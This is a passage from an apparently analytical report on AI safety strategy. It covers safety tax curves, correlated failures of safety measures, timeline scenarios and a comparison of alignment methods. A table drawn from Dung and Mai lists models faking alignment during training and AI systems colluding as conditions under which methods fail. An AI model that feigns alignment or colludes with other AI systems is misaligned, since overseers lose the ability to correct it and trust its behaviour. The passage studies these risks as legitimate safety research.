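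If safety work moderately speeds up AI as a side effect, the best division of effort changes only a little. Estimates of how far ChatGPT's release brought AI forward ranged from one to 16 weeks. If bringing AI forward by a year raises the chance of early arrival by 5 percentage points, then at that rate 16 weeks raises it by about 1.5 points.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers another way to estimate the added risk from bringing AI forward. It starts from a guess that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Bringing AI forward by 16 weeks would then add about 0.3 points to the risk, so a stopgap with that side effect is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than that. The calculation treats every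 week as equally useful. Soares's example shows how this could be wrong, because losing the last few months of a necessary chain would add far more risk.

Waiting also exposes people to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Natural disasters add almost nothing to these dangers, since the paper uses an estimate of one in 10,000 for their existential risk over a century. New technologies such as synthetic biology could add much more, which would make developing AI sooner less harmful on balance.

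A commenter on Soares's post thought the more important interval was between the time people roughly understood how AGI would work and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Keeping deployed AI systems close to the best that is technically possible might lengthen this interval, and the commenter guessed that each doubling of it could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's value. Another commenter replied that the interval would probably be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it. If so, experience with today's systems may not give people the warning that a stopgap depends on.

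### How the cost of safety changes

The best division of effort may also change as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, plots the safety investment a technology needs at each level of capability. He measures the safety tax as the ratio of total safety investment to total capability investment.

He distinguishes problems with a lasting solution from problems that need constant attention. Builders who switch to fire-resistant materials can use them in ever larger buildings, so the investment they need levels off, but computer security keeps getting more expensive because new systems give attackers new ways in. Most technologies combine the two, with a large research cost and a smaller permanent one.

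A full theory would resemble the fire-resistant materials, and a series of stopgaps would resemble computer security. In the invented figures below, the theory takes 500 units to develop and then 1 per cent of capability investment to apply. The tax for stopgaps starts low but multiplies by five whenever capability investment multiplies by ten.

| Total invested in capability | Safety investment with stopgaps alone | Tax | Safety investment with theory alone | Tax |
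|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 501 | 501% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 510 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 600 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 250% | 1,500 | 1.5% |

Developers can afford only stopgaps at first and only the theory later. If they use stopgaps until capability investment reaches 1,000 and have finished the theory by then, they will have spent 610 on safety, a tax of 61 per cent. After that the tax falls towards 1 per cent. Paying for both during the changeover is the hardest part.

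Cotton-Barratt expects a peak like this for most dangerous technologies, because at some point people have to put resources into unfinished research as well as into the precautions they already take. He thinks the height of the peak matters most, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts, and how high the tax stays afterwards. He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Work on the theory before then lowers the peak.

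The table assumes that 500 units are certain to produce a theory. Cotton-Barratt allows for uncertainty by drawing a separate curve for each level of risk. The curves lie close together for a well-understood problem but may be far apart for AI, so a tax that looks sufficient could still leave a large risk.

The models also assume that total world spending is set by a single decision-maker, but competing companies each set their own. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model in which each company divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it beat its rivals. Under those conditions, companies may refuse safety spending that would be worthwhile for everyone collectively, and may fund only the cheap early stopgaps.

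### Measures that fail together

Developers who have several stopgaps must decide whether to add another or work on something different. Suppose each of three measures fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all the failures have the same cause, the three fail together 20 per cent of the time, and the second and third measures add nothing.

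Real measures probably lie between these extremes. In the next table, each measure still fails 20 per cent of the time overall, but some of those failures have a cause that makes all three fail together.

| Chance that a shared cause defeats all three | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

Even an unlikely shared cause of failure accounts for most of the remaining risk. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one cause defeats all the existing measures, adding a fourth of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure only from 5.4 to 5.1 per cent. A fourth measure that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 2.7 per cent, so an unreliable measure can reduce the risk more than a reliable one if it works differently.

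Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined which alignment methods share causes of failure. They compared seven methods, of which the report has already described four: training on human feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate and Scientist AI. The others are:

- *AI feedback*, in which an AI judges another's answers by a set of written rules
- *representation engineering*, which finds patterns in a neural network's activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them
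- *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result

Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions would give each method a significant chance of failing.

| Condition | Methods at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay a high safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
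| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
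| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Five of the conditions put human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training at risk, so combining these methods leaves all five gaps open. All three take little extra effort because they fit the way companies already train models, which is also why they share so many weaknesses.

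Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because bad generalisation from alignment training is the only condition that threatens both. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general AI trained with debate, and nobody had shown that the two methods work well together.

These are two researchers' judgements, and they call their analysis exploratory. They did not estimate probabilities, so a method at risk under one condition might still be more dangerous than a method at risk under five. The table follows their summary, but their discussion is less favourable in places. They write that iterated amplification might be open to deception and collusion, and that a very capable Scientist AI might become an agent or do harm without being one.

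Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails for different reasons over one that fails less often. The methods that differ most from present practice have the highest safety tax, so they suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them than companies in a race. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

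The comparison left out monitoring, safety tests and regulation. These don't depend on training a model successfully, so they may add more protection than another variety of feedback training. A full theory of Friendly AI could add protection for the same reason, unless its designers and the people who build the stopgaps share a mistaken belief.

### Whether to plan for short timelines

By 2026, the early case in Cotton-Barratt's model was close enough for researchers to consider particular dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good someone's work would do if a given scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

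The usual argument for focusing on the shortest timeline is that fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. It roughly estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with nearly all the power. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

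Forethought thinks researchers who can start work immediately should concentrate on short timelines. It thinks funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well, and that people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should plan for timelines of ten years or more.

The decision also depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 3 points in the 2027 scenario or 1 point in the 2035 scenario, and the future is worth 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario. Work for 2027 has more than twice the leverage, 3 to 1.3. But if the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is four times as likely, work for 2035 has the higher expected value, 5.2 to 3.

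Forethought's estimates come from two researchers, who warn that their ranking might have been different on another day. The 2027 scenario has also come closer since January 2026, and by December only about a year remained. That is enough time to improve or spread existing stopgaps but hardly enough to begin a theory.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord returned to the question he had considered in 2014 and argued for planning across a wide range of dates for the arrival of transformative AI. His 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. Such planning includes hedging against an early arrival, but foundational research and training new researchers keep much of their value because AI may come late.

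Ord's range is too wide to settle how to divide the effort. Suppose the probability within it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 10 per cent below the range and 10 per cent above it. The chance that AI arrives within 10 years is then about 37 per cent, and within 20 years about 53 per cent. In the example with two projects, the best share for stopgaps is 14 per cent if "early" means within 10 years and 37 per cent if it means within 20. The right cut-off is the time needed to finish a useful theory, which nobody knows.

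### Questions that can wait for AI

If AI will soon do much of the research, people could leave part of the work to it. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that strategy researchers should concentrate on decisions people must make before AI multiplies research capacity a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years. Work that only matters after that point will be much easier then, so the essay recommends postponing most questions about aligning superintelligent AI, but still doing a little work on them in case researchers have misjudged what can wait.

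How much people lose by postponing the theory depends on how long the period of abundant AI research lasts before the danger arrives. Suppose people could do five more years of work at today's rate, and AI help then makes research a hundred times faster. If the fast period lasts a year, it produces 100 years' worth of work, and the first five years contribute less than 5 per cent of the total. If it lasts a month, it produces just over eight years' worth, and the first five years contribute about 38 per cent. Postponing the theory therefore makes sense only if people expect the fast period to last long enough, and a stopgap or a pause could provide that time.

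The essay makes an exception for basic concepts. AI may be able to answer questions within an existing framework before it can devise a better one, so clearer concepts would make its help more useful. Some conceptual work may also take many years of thought, as Soares argued.

One model divides the theory of Friendly AI by how soon people need to work on each part. AI systems can already prove difficult theorems, so researchers can reasonably leave much of the remaining mathematics until AI can help more. They have less reason to postpone the parts that depend on human judgement, such as stating what an AI should value or deciding what a proof about its goals would need to show.
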